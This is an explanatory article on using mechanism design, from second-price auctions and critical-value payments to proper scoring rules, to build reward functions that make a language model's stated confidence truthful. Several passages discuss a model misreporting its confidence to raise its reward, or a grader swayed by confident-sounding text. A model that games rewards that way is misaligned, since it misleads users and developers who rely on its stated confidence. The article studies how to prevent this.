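# Dominant-Strategy Truthfulness as a Design Target for Reward Models

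## What does it mean for honest self-assessment to be a dominant strategy?

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies rules for collecting private information. When an auctioneer asks bidders what an item is worth to them, or a government asks citizens what they would pay for a bridge, any of them may gain by lying. The field looks for rules, especially about who pays what, under which nobody gains by lying. One of its most demanding standards is dominant-strategy truthfulness, which requires that an honest report serve each person at least as well as any other report, whatever everyone else does.

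Language models raise a similar problem. A model can state the probability that its answer is right, and people can use that probability to decide whether to rely on the answer or check it. Developers train these models on numerical rewards, which can depend on the stated probability. Such a reward works much like a payment, and mechanism design has exact results on which payments make honesty the best choice.

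### Training on rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. At that stage the model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences.

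Part of that further training is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is called the policy model, because a "policy" in this field is whatever chooses the actions. Developers draw a prompt from a collection, the policy model generates one or more responses, and a scoring procedure gives each response a single number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of high-scoring responses become more likely. In the standard set-up, the reward applies to the response as a whole, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Each round is therefore self-contained, which makes it easier to compare to a one-off auction.

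For a mathematics problem, an answer key or a program can supply the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. No program can check whether a reply to someone panicking about a presentation is good. For such cases developers train a reward model, usually a second language model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and outputs a number for the quality of any text. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach later models followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that came next. Lambert stresses that such a reward is a proxy for what people want, so training too hard against it can go wrong. The grader is the answer key, program, person or reward model that decides whether an answer is correct.

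### An answer and "70% sure"

Suppose a user asks a policy model to take the third decimal digit of the square root of 867, multiply it by the square root of 456, and round to the nearest integer. The model answers 85 and says it is 70% sure. That percentage is its self-assessment, or stated confidence, written c, so here c = 0.7. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) uses this question to illustrate problems where one slip yields a plausible wrong answer. The square root of 867 is 29.4448…, so the digit is 4 and the product is about 85.4. Rounding the root to 29.445 first would give the digit 5 and a final answer of 107.

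The 70% figure needs interpretation because the answer, 85, is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once the model has written its answer, the objective probability that it is correct is either 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain which. The true belief, p, is the probability supported by the policy model's own information. Users and developers see c but not p.

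Models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their results. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and measured the average squared gap between stated confidence c and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% scores 0.1875. Two models scored 0.103, while five did worse than the guesser. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance on the 87 usable conjectures was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its ratings were still informative, since a solved problem had a higher rating than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Selection probably explains part of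 the overconfidence, because picking problems with high ratings favors those the model has overestimated.

Neither study can distinguish a mistaken belief from a misreported one. A stated confidence of 90% may match a p that is far too high, or it may overstate a p that was more accurate. Truthfulness depends only on the gap between c and p, so a truthful report can still be wrong.

### Payments and utility

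Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, a chapter of the 2007 textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory*, sets out the standard model. Each participant holds some private information and makes a report, which may be true or false. The rules turn all the reports into an outcome, such as who gets the item, and a payment for each participant. The participant's utility is

utility = value of the outcome − payment.

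Economists call utility of this form quasilinear. Value and payment enter separately, and every unit of payment counts the same. A bidder who values a painting at 10 and gets it for 7 is as well off as one who receives 3 in cash. The formula doesn't describe a bidder who is short of money, for whom paying the seventh unit hurts more than paying the first.

Payments matter because honesty is very hard to secure without them. Nisan proves the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers participants who can only rank the outcomes. If there are at least three outcomes, all attainable, and participants may hold any ranking, the only rule that never rewards a false ranking is dictatorship, where one participant's ranking determines the outcome.

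### Dominance and equilibrium

Let u(r, s) be a participant's utility from reporting r when everyone else does s. By Sgroi's definition in *Dominant Strategies*, a report r is strictly dominant if u(r, s) > u(r′, s) for every other report r′ and every s. In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual example, confessing is strictly dominant because it means one year in prison instead of two if the other prisoner stays silent, and four instead of five if the other confesses.

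A report r is weakly dominant if u(r, s) ≥ u(r′, s) for every r′ and every s, and if for each r′ there is at least one s where the inequality is strict. Nisan's definition omits the second condition, but it matters for self-assessment. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the value of c, honest confidence does no worse than any other figure, but neither does a constant 100%. Without the second condition, this reward would count as making honesty dominant, though it gives no reason to be honest.

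Equilibrium truthfulness is a weaker standard. It requires only that honesty maximise a participant's expected utility when all the others are honest and their private information follows a known probability distribution. If the others deviate, or the assumed distribution is wrong, honesty is no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy.

Dominance appeals to designers because they do not have to know what participants believe about one another, and participants do not have to work out what the others will do. If honesty is weakly dominant, it maximises expected utility under any belief about the others. Most games have no dominant strategy, but as Nisan points out, a mechanism designer can choose the game.

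### A second-price auction

William Vickrey analysed the best-known example in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids for one item. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and the losers pay nothing. Suppose Ann values the item at 10, Ben at 7 and Cal at 4. If all three bid their values, Ann wins, pays 7 and gets a utility of 3, while Ben and Cal get 0.

The first case is overbidding. If Ann bids 12, she still wins and still pays 7. If Ben bids 9, he still loses. If Ben bids 11, he wins, but he pays Ann's bid of 10 for something worth 7 to him, so his utility is −3.

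Underbidding doesn't help either. If Ann bids 8, she still wins and pays the same price, which is Ben's bid. If she bids 6, Ben wins and she loses her gain of 3. If Ben or Cal bids lower, they still lose.

These cases assume that the other bidders are honest. The argument does not depend on this assumption, because only the highest rival bid matters to Ben, however his rivals chose their bids. The table gives his utility for three possible bids.

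| Ben's bid (his value is 7) | Highest rival bid 4 | Highest rival bid 6 | Highest rival bid 8 | Highest rival bid 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The honest bid of 7 does at least as well as the other bids in every column. It does better than the bid of 5 when the highest rival bid is 6, and better than the bid of 9 when the highest rival bid is 8. In the outer columns all three bids do equally well, so honesty is weakly rather than strictly dominant. The same holds for any value. An overbid changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between the bidder's value and the overbid, and then the bidder wins at a loss. An underbid changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between the underbid and the value, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. If the highest rival bid equals the value, winning and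 losing are both worth 0.

A bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price they pay if they do. This is the first of Nisan's two conditions, which together characterise every truthful mechanism with payments.

### Why a first-price auction rewards shading

If the winner instead pays the winning bid, Ann gains nothing by bidding her value of 10, because she wins but pays 10. If Ben bids 7, she would do better to bid just above 7, for a gain of almost 3. Bidding below one's value is called shading. How far Ann should shade depends on Ben's bid, which she cannot see. If he shades to 5, her best bid is just above 5.

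We can't say anything definite about a first-price auction without assuming something about the bidders' beliefs. Nisan considers two bidders whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose Bob bids half his value. If Alice, with value a, bids x (at most ½), she wins with probability 2x and gains a − x when she does. Her expected utility is 2x(a − x), which is highest at x = a/2. So if either bidder bids half their value, the other's best response is to do the same. The seller's expected revenue is then 1/3, the same as in a second-price auction.

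A designer could build the halving into the rules, so that the highest report wins and the winner pays half of that report. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but it is not dominant. Suppose Bob reports 0.2 whatever his value, and Alice's value is 0.8. Alice would win the item for 0.4 by reporting honestly, but for only 0.105 by reporting 0.21.

Dropping the payment altogether is worse still. If the item goes free to whoever claims to value it most, every bidder gains by exaggerating.

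### From bids to stated confidence

In self-assessment, the policy model takes the bidder's place. Its true belief p corresponds to the bidder's private value, and its stated confidence c corresponds to the bid. The payment becomes part of the reward, so a charge lowers the reward and a credit raises it.

A threshold can play the role of the highest rival bid. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a rule under which the model abstains if its stated confidence is below a threshold t and otherwise lets its answer stand. Suppose the developers set t without looking at c, give a reward of 1 for a correct answer that stands, subtract t for every answer that stands, and give 0 for abstaining. With p = 0.7, letting the answer stand earns 0.7 − t on average. At t = 0.6 that is a gain of 0.1, which the model would miss by stating 0.5. At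 t = 0.8 it is a loss of 0.1, which the model would incur by stating 0.9. Stating 0.7 avoids both mistakes, just as Ben's bid of 7 does.

A reward gives an incentive for honesty when honest self-assessments score best on average. Training makes higher-scoring responses more likely, so it should favour these assessments. This doesn't require a language model to want reward the way a bidder wants money.

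The mapping rests on several assumptions, any of which could fail. A policy model writes the answer it rates, whereas a bidder does not choose what is on sale. Sealed bids fix the price in an auction, but a reward model used as the grader may respond to how confident the text sounds. There may be no answer key, or the self-assessment may affect what happens after it is scored. The training algorithm, often GRPO, has to pass the rewards on unchanged. Quasilinear utility also has to describe a system whose only equivalent of money is a number used to update its parameters.

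## Which payment rules make truthful reporting dominant?

A theorem in Nisan's chapter of *Algorithmic Game Theory* extends the logic of the second-price auction to all mechanisms with payments. It states that no agent can ever gain by lying if and only if the mechanism meets two conditions.

### The two conditions

Take one agent and hold everyone else's reports fixed. The agent has a true value v(a) for each outcome a, and it reports values that may or may not be the true ones. The report leads to an outcome and a payment. A payment is always an amount the agent pays, so a negative payment is money it receives. The mechanism is truthful, or strategyproof, exactly when two things hold for every agent and every set of reports by the others:

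1. *Fixed price tags.* Each outcome a that the agent can bring about has a price tag q(a). The agent pays q(a) whenever a results, whichever report led to it.
2. *Best choice.* Among the outcomes the agent can bring about, the mechanism selects one with the highest reported value minus price tag.

The price tags may depend on the other agents' reports, but the agent's own report can change its payment only by changing the outcome.

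The two conditions are sufficient. When both hold, any report gives the agent some outcome a at price q(a), for a utility of v(a) − q(a). An honest report makes the mechanism select the outcome that maximizes this utility. A false report leads to an outcome from the same set, at the same prices, so it can't do better.

These conditions are also necessary. Suppose two reports lead to the same outcome but require different payments. An agent whose true values match the report with the higher payment gains by submitting the other. Now suppose each outcome x has a fixed price q(x), but for some true values v the mechanism selects a when another report would lead to b, and v(b) − q(b) > v(a) − q(a). An agent with values v gains by submitting that other report.

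The theorem guarantees only that honesty never does worse than misreporting, while weak dominance also requires that honesty sometimes do strictly better. A mechanism that ignores all reports meets both of the theorem's conditions but not this requirement, because each agent gets the same outcome whatever it reports.

### A menu the agent cannot alter

Put another way, the theorem is that the agent gets its favorite item from a menu it cannot change. Hammond proved a version of this in 1979. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, use it to describe mechanisms in two steps. First, the other participants' reports determine the agent's menu, which is everything it could obtain by varying its own report. Then the agent gets its favorite item from that menu, according to its report. When there are payments, each item is an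 outcome and its price.

Suppose a university lets each laboratory book a shared microscope for half a day, a full day or not at all, and uses the other laboratories' reports to set its prices.

| Outcome | Value to the laboratory | Price tag | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half a day | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Full day | 9 | 6 | 3 |

If the laboratory reports honestly, it gets half a day and a utility of 4. If it claims that a full day is worth 12, the mechanism computes 12 − 6 = 6 for the full day and assigns it, but the laboratory's real utility is 3. If it claims that half a day is worth only 1, it also gets the full day. Every possible report gives the laboratory a utility of 0, 3 or 4.

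The university breaks the price-tag condition if it selects the outcome as before but charges the laboratory a third of its reported value for half a day. An honest laboratory still pays 2. If the laboratory instead reports 3 for half a day and 6 for a full day, the mechanism still selects half a day (3 − 2 = 1, against 6 − 6 = 0) but charges only 1, so lying raises the laboratory's utility from 4 to 5.

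The laboratory can also gain by lying if the best-choice condition fails. Suppose the prices stay fixed, but the university assigns whichever outcome the laboratory reports valuing most, regardless of price. If the laboratory reports truthfully, it gets the full day and a utility of 3. If it reports that a full day is worth only 5, it gets half a day and a utility of 4.

The menu may be hard to spot in a mechanism's rules. In Deferred Acceptance, a standard procedure for matching applicants to institutions, applicants propose to institutions in order of preference, and each institution provisionally keeps the best applicant so far. An honest ranking is dominant for applicants, but no menu appears in that description. Gonczarowski and colleagues find an applicant's menu by running the procedure without her and with the institutions proposing. Her menu consists of the institutions that rank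 her above the applicant they are matched with in that run. This matters in practice because participants in truthful mechanisms often submit reports that can only hurt them, perhaps because they do not see that honesty is safe.

For any truthful matching mechanism, a designer can find the institutions an applicant could match with by running the mechanism once per institution, with the applicant listing only that institution, and noting which runs produce a match. With payments, the designer can similarly vary one agent's report while holding everything else fixed. If the same outcome ever comes with two different charges, the mechanism is not truthful.

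### Monotone rules and the critical value

Some outcome rules cannot be made truthful by any payments. Suppose that values v lead to outcome a, and values v′ lead to outcome b. Honesty at v requires v(a) − q(a) ≥ v(b) − q(b), and honesty at v′ requires v′(b) − q(b) ≥ v′(a) − q(a). When we add the two inequalities, the price tags cancel:

v(a) − v(b) ≥ v′(a) − v′(b).

If truthful reporting is dominant, a change of report that moves the outcome from a to b cannot lower the reported value of b relative to a. Nisan calls this weak monotonicity. If the possible valuations form a convex set (any average of two possible valuations is also possible), then every outcome rule with this property has payments that make truthful reporting dominant.

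In the simplest case, an agent either wins, which is worth v to it, or loses, which is worth 0, and losers pay nothing. The rule for choosing winners is monotone if every report higher than a winning report also wins. An agent whose report determines whether it wins then has a critical value, below which its report loses and above which it wins. The mechanism is truthful exactly when the rule is monotone and every winner pays the critical value.

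This follows from the two general conditions. Under fixed price tags, winning has a single price q. Under best choice, the agent wins if its value is above q and loses if it is below, so the rule is monotone and q is its critical value. Conversely, if a monotone rule charges winners the critical value, the price of winning is fixed and the agent wins exactly when its reported value exceeds that price. If the agent wins whatever it reports, there is no critical value, and any fixed price keeps truthful reporting dominant.

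Suppose the critical value is 6. If winners pay only 4, an agent with a value of 5 can report 7, win, and gain 1. If winners pay 8, an agent with a value of 7 who reports honestly wins but ends up 1 worse off, so it would rather report 5. If a rule isn't monotone, no price can make it truthful. Suppose a report of 4 wins and a report of 7 loses. An agent with a value of 4 will report honestly only if the price is at most 4, but an agent with a value of 7 will do so only if the price is at least 7.

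In the threshold rule for self-assessment, the threshold t is the critical value, and the policy model pays it whenever its answer stands.

The winner need not be the agent with the highest value. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, derived the auctions that maximize a seller's expected revenue, and some of them favor weaker bidders. Suppose the seller has no use for the item and believes that Ann's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 60, and Ben's between 0 and 100. Each bidder's score is then twice the bid minus the top of the bidder's range, and the higher score wins if it is above zero. If Ann bids 45 and Ben bids 60, their scores are 30 and 20, so Ann wins. She pays her critical value of 40, the bid at which her score would have equalled Ben's. If the seller is wrong about the ranges, the auction may raise less money, but bidding truthfully is still the best strategy,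 because the ranges affect Ann's critical value without giving her any control over it.

### Payments for a divisible quantity

Many rules award an amount instead of a yes or no. Let p be the agent's true value per unit, c the value it reports, x(c) the quantity it receives and M(c) what it pays. Its utility is p·x(c) − M(c). If an agent that reports zero pays nothing, honesty is optimal exactly when x never falls as c rises and

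M(c) = c·x(c) − ∫₀ᶜ x(z) dz.

To derive the formula, take an agent with value p and another with a slightly higher value c. Neither may gain by submitting the other's report, so

p·[x(c) − x(p)] ≤ M(c) − M(p) ≤ c·[x(c) − x(p)].

Because c is larger than p, both inequalities can hold only if x(c) ≥ x(p). As c approaches p, the two bounds converge. The agent therefore pays for each small addition to the quantity at a per-unit price equal to the lowest report that qualifies for it. Adding up these charges from 0 to c gives the formula, which is the critical-value rule applied unit by unit.

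Suppose an agent gets nothing for a report below 2, one unit for a report from 2 up to 5, and three units for a report of 5 or more. An agent that reports 6 pays 2 for the first unit and 5 for each of the other two, for a total of 12. The formula gives the same payment, since 6 × 3 minus the area under x from 0 to 6 is 18 − 6 = 12. If the agent's true value is 6, its utility is 18 − 12 = 6. If it reported 4 instead, it would get one unit for 2, and its utility would be 6 − 2 = 4. An agent with a true value of 4 gets a utility of 4 − 2 = 2 from reporting truthfully, but 12 − 12 = 0 from reporting 6.

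The formula also guarantees honesty for any rule x that never falls. Substituting it into the agent's utility shows that reporting c instead of p costs the agent

∫ from c to p of [x(z) − x(c)] dz.

If c is below p, x(z) is at least x(c) throughout the range, so the integral cannot be negative. If c is above p, the bracket is zero or negative and the direction of integration is reversed, so the integral is again zero or more.

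Myerson proved the result for an equilibrium, averaging over the other bidders' values. *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025), a set of Brown University lecture notes, states it for dominant strategies, with the others' reports fixed at arbitrary values.

The quantity x can also be a probability of winning. Honesty then maximises the agent's expected utility before the random draw, provided the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it values an even chance of 2 or nothing the same as a certain 1. Nisan contrasts this with a stronger guarantee, in which the draw selects among mechanisms that are each truthful, so honesty is best even for an agent that knows the result of the draw.

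Once the outcome rule is fixed, a designer has little freedom over payments. If the possible values form a connected set, two payment rules that make truthful reporting dominant under that outcome rule can differ only by an amount that does not depend on the agent's own report. Gaps in the set allow more freedom. For example, if values must be whole numbers, truthful reporting may remain dominant after a small change to a price.

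An honest agent's utility in this setting is the area under x from 0 to p. Its slope is x(p), which never falls, so the utility is convex in p. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) proves a theorem of this form that covers both truthful mechanisms and proper scoring rules, which score a stated probability so that the expected score is highest when the agent states its true belief. In both cases, the agent's expected payoff from any fixed report is a straight line when plotted against its private information. The honest report gives the highest line at every point, so the honest agent's utility is the upper edge of these lines, which is always convex.

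### Several agents: paying for the harm

With several agents, a designer often wants the outcome that maximises the total of everyone's values. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism achieves this. It selects the outcome with the highest total reported value, and in its usual form it charges each agent the harm that its presence does to the others:

payment = the most the others could have had without the agent − what the others get at the selected outcome.

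Both conditions hold. The price of outcome a is H, the amount the others could have had, minus the others' total reported value for a. Neither term depends on the agent's report. The agent's utility from a is its own value plus the others' total, minus H. Since H is the same for every outcome, the outcome with the highest total value is also the agent's best outcome at these prices. The second-price auction is a special case, because the second-highest bidder would get the item if the winner were absent.

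Nisan applies the mechanism to a public project, which a government builds only if the citizens' values add up to more than the cost. Suppose a bridge costs 12 and is worth 7 to Ann, 4 to Ben and 3 to Cal. The total is 14, so the government builds it. Without Ann, the total would be 7 and the government would not build it. Her presence therefore costs the government 12 and benefits Ben and Cal by 7, and she pays the difference, 5. Ben pays 2 and Cal pays 1 by the same calculation.

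These payments add up to 8, which leaves the government 4 short. Nisan shows that no truthful mechanism can build exactly the worthwhile projects, leave no citizen worse off and always recover the cost.

The guarantee also doesn't cover people who lie together. If Ann and Ben both claim a value of 12, the bridge goes ahead with or without either of them, so neither pays anything.

### When there are no payments

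Without payments, an agent's report can affect only which outcome it gets. If there are three or more outcomes and agents may rank them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that only dictatorships then make truthful reporting dominant. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) describes a dictatorship as a mechanism in which one agent's menu contains every outcome and everyone else's contains a single outcome.

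Under plurality voting, by contrast, a voter can gain by lying. Suppose candidates b and c have four votes each, candidate a has none, and ties go to c. The last voter prefers a to b and b to c. Her menu contains only b and c, since her vote cannot elect a. If she votes honestly for a, the rule selects c, the worse item on her menu, so she does better by voting for b, which elects b.

The theorem does not rule out truthful rules in every setting. With two candidates, majority voting is truthful, because a voter either decides the result or has no effect on it. Truthful rules also exist where each agent cares only about its own part of the outcome. For example, if applicants take turns choosing from the remaining places, each applicant's menu is whatever the earlier ones left, so none gains by choosing anything but their favorite.

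Payments allow more truthful mechanisms, but they can't make every choice rule truthful. Roberts proved that if at least three outcomes are attainable and agents with quasilinear utility may hold any values, the only truthful mechanisms are variants of VCG that weight agents differently or add fixed bonuses to outcomes.

### What depends on quasilinear utility

The fixed menu doesn't require an agent's utility to equal value minus price. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, point out that the two conditions characterise truthful mechanisms without randomness for all agents who strictly prefer to pay less. The best-choice condition then refers to the agent's reported utility from each outcome at its price.

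The report may have to include a budget as well as values, though. Suppose a full day with the microscope is worth 12 to the laboratory and costs 6, half a day is worth 6 and costs 2, and the laboratory has only 5 to spend. A mechanism that subtracts prices from reported values gets 6 for the full day and 4 for half a day, so it assigns the full day, which the laboratory can't afford. The laboratory would do better to understate the value of a full day. If the university instead shows the laboratory the price list and lets it choose, the laboratory takes half a day and has nothing to gain by misrepresenting its values.

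In the win-or-lose case, the critical-value rule still makes truthful reporting dominant if agents are asked to report the most they would be willing to pay. An agent prefers winning at any price below that maximum and losing at any price above it, even if each additional dollar matters more to it as it pays more. Myerson's integral requires a stronger assumption, that utility equals a constant value per unit times the quantity, minus the payment.

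VCG relies on a payment that adds the other agents' values, one for one, to the agent's own utility. Ma and colleagues show that a generalised version works for a somewhat broader class of preferences, called parallel. For an agent with parallel preferences, the extra amount it would pay to have outcome a instead of b does not depend on the price of b. The options are much narrower when there are three or more outcomes and agents can have any quasilinear preferences or one additional type that isn't parallel. In that case, if a truthful mechanism never pays agents and never leaves an honest agent worse off than with its least-preferred outcome for free, it must be a fixed-price dictatorship, in which one agent chooses an outcome from a list of fixed prices.

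These payments don't have to be money. Nehama (2019), in *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise*, argues that VCG works because the designer can fine each agent on a continuous scale, and that agents need not share a currency. A deduction from a reward could serve as such a fine if it entered the policy model's utility separately from the value of the outcome.

A fixed-price dictatorship is acceptable for self-assessment because the policy model is the only agent and the developers set the prices. But the developers also want to infer the model's belief from its choice, and that inference depends on the form of its utility. Suppose the price of letting an answer stand is 0.6, so that a correct answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6. A model with quasilinear utility lets the answer stand if p is above 0.6. A model that counted losses double would do so only if p were above 0.75. At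 p = 0.7 it would abstain, and developers who inferred that p was below 0.6 would be wrong.

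## How does paying the critical value become a scoring rule for confidence?

If letting an answer stand always costs 0.6, developers learn only whether the policy model's true belief p is above or below 0.6. To learn p itself, they can ask for a stated confidence c and use it to decide which bets to take at many prices. The average payoff across those prices is a scoring rule. When all prices from 0 to 1 are equally likely, it is half the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train language models in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The RLCR reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between c and that result.

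### A bet at a price the model cannot influence

Under the threshold rule for self-assessment, an answer stands only if c is above a threshold t. When the answer stands, the model pays t, its critical value, for a bet that returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The bet meets both of Nisan's conditions, because its price does not depend on c and the model buys it exactly when the reported value c exceeds that price. A model that reports honestly therefore buys every bet that is profitable on average and no others.

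Experimental economists have used this device since Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described it in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* in 1964. A participant who owns a gamble names the lowest price at which she would sell it, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is above her price, she sells for the amount offered. Otherwise, she plays the gamble. The procedure works like a second-price auction in which a random offer replaces the rival bids.

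Healy's lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, updated in 2026, present a version for probabilities as a list of 100 choices. In row 40, for example, the participant chooses between $8 if some event happens and a 40% chance of $8. A participant who states 70% gets the bet on the event in rows 1 to 70 and the fixed chance in the rest. The experimenter picks one row at random and carries out that choice. Someone who believes 70% but states 90% gets the less attractive option in rows 71 to 90 and the same option as before in every other row. The argument holds whatever the probability of picking each row.

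### Averaging over the prices

The developers don't have to draw a price. As *Better prediction of probabilities through auctions* (2015) points out, they can wait for the result and then pay what the report would have earned on average over all the prices. Suppose t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A report of c buys at every price from 0 to c. If the answer is right, each purchase earns 1 − t, so the average payoff is

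∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = c − c²/2.

If the answer is wrong, each purchase loses t, and the average payoff is

−∫₀ᶜ t dt = −c²/2.

The RLCR reward is 1 − (1 − c)² = 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Each is twice the average payoff from the bets, and doubling every payoff does not change which report is best.

Myerson's payment formula gives the same result. With uniform prices, a report of c buys the bet with probability c, so the "quantity" in the formula is x(c) = c. The charge is then c × c − c²/2 = c²/2, which is the amount subtracted whether the answer is right or wrong. Healy's list pays ½ more than the bets do, because a participant who declines the bet on the event keeps a fixed chance of the prize instead of getting nothing, and those fixed chances average ½ over the whole list.

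For a model with true belief p, the expected RLCR reward is 2pc − c². If p = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.98 − 0.49 = 0.49, and stating 0.9 earns 1.26 − 0.81 = 0.45. The reward is 0.04 lower because the model buys bets at prices between 0.7 and 0.9. Those prices come up a fifth of the time and the average loss on them is 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.02, which is 0.04 on the RLCR scale. Stating 0.5 also earns 0.45, because the model misses profitable bets at prices between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, stating c instead of p lowers the expected reward by (c − p)².

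Squaring the gap is essential. If the reward subtracted the plain gap between c and the result, a right answer would earn 1 − (1 − c) = c and a wrong one would earn −c. With p = 0.7, the expected reward would be 0.4c, so the model would do best to state 100%. Each small increase in c would gain as much if the answer is right as it would lose if the answer is wrong, as a bet at a price of 0.5 does. A model that raised its report from 0.8 to 0.9 would be buying more bets at 0.5, well below their critical values. Healy shows that the best report under this kind of linear rule is always 0% or 100%, depending on whether the belief is below or above 50%.

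The derivation extends to questions with several possible answers. The model states a probability for each answer, and the developers settle a separate bet on each one, at a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for that bet. Averaged over these prices, the total payoff follows the quadratic scoring rule for several outcomes, which is the probability stated for the right answer minus half the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities.

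### One price or many

If the developers always set t = 0.6, a model with p = 0.7 earns 0.1 on average whether it states 0.7, 0.61 or 1. The score is proper because an honest report never earns less on average than another report, but it isn't strictly proper because some other reports earn the same. Using more values of t narrows the range of ties without removing them. With values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, for instance, reports of 0.55 and 0.7 still lead to the same bets.

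If the price can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, some prices lie between any false report and p, and honesty does strictly better at those prices. Honesty is therefore weakly dominant. Many reports still tie at any one price, but every false report does worse than honesty on average over all prices, so honesty is the only best report and the score is strictly proper.

*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) states that the scoring rule is strict exactly when every interval of prices has positive weight. If the developers never used prices above 0.8, a model would have no reason to distinguish 85% from 95%.

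### What dominance covers

Honesty is best at every price, so it remains best even if the developers describe the distribution of prices wrongly.

Honesty is guaranteed to maximise only the average reward over the two possible results, weighted by p, the chance that the answer is right. No single report is best for both results. If the model states 0.7 and its answer is right, it receives 0.91 in RLCR units, but it would have received 1 by stating 1. If the answer is wrong, it receives −0.49, but it would have received 0 by stating 0.

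In the second-price auction, Ben knows the item is worth 7 to him, so he can work out his gain at any price. The value of the model's bet is uncertain, either 1 or 0, so its expected value p takes the place of Ben's 7. This substitution is valid only if the model's utility is proportional to its reward.

The price must also carry no information about whether the answer is right. Suppose the developers already know the result, and charge 0.9 for bets on right answers and 0.5 for bets on wrong ones. The model's report does not affect these prices, but a model that honestly states 0.7 buys only when its answer is wrong, and loses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on average. It would do better to state 0.4 and buy nothing. A price drawn at random, or a fixed average over all prices, avoids this problem.

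*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) discusses the same bets from a philosophical perspective and adds the assumption that neither the belief nor the bet affects whether the event happens. This assumption holds for confidence in an answer that is already written, as long as the grader looks only at the answer.

### Other weightings of the prices

Developers can make some prices more likely than others, or offer larger bets at some prices. The weight m(t) combines the two, so it is high where bets are likely or large. Honesty is best at each price separately, so any nonnegative weighting gives a proper score.

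Schervish proved the converse in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). With some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted collection of bets of this kind, plus an amount that may depend on the result but not on the report. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces an earlier form of the theorem to 1966 and loosely compares the theorem to the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into simple waves.

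*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* contains a short proof for smooth scores. Let S₁(c) be the score for stating c when the answer is right, and S₀(c) the score when it is wrong. A model with belief t expects t·S₁(c) + (1 − t)·S₀(c). If honesty is best, this expression has its maximum at c = t, so its slope there is zero:

t·S₁′(t) + (1 − t)·S₀′(t) = 0.

It follows that S₁′(t)/(1 − t) = −S₀′(t)/t. If we call this common value m(t), then S₁′(t) = (1 − t)·m(t) and S₀′(t) = −t·m(t). As the report rises past t, the score therefore changes just as it would if the model bought bets at price t with weight m(t). Under the RLCR reward, S₁′(t) = 2(1 − t) and S₀′(t) = −2t, so the weight is 2 at every price. For any proper score, stating c instead of p costs

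∫ from c to p of (p − t)·m(t) dt,

which adds up the losses on all the bets that the report wrongly buys or misses.

Levinstein gives these weights a practical meaning. Alice is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If she carries it, she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. She should carry it if the chance of rain is above 2/5. Relative to the better choice for the weather, she loses 2 by carrying it on a dry day and 3 by going without it in the rain. Five bets that each cost 0.4 and pay 1 if it rains produce the same losses, because buying them loses 2 if it stays dry, and declining them forgoes a gain of 3 if it rains.

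Someone who will use a probability to make decisions can therefore set m(t) according to how likely a decision with threshold t is and how much is at stake in it. Equal weights suit a person whose decisions could have any threshold, with similar stakes at each. Other cases call for uneven weights. A homeowner deciding how much to pay for fire insurance cares about the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of a fire. Someone deciding whether to cancel a picnic cares mostly about whether the chance of rain is above or below about half.

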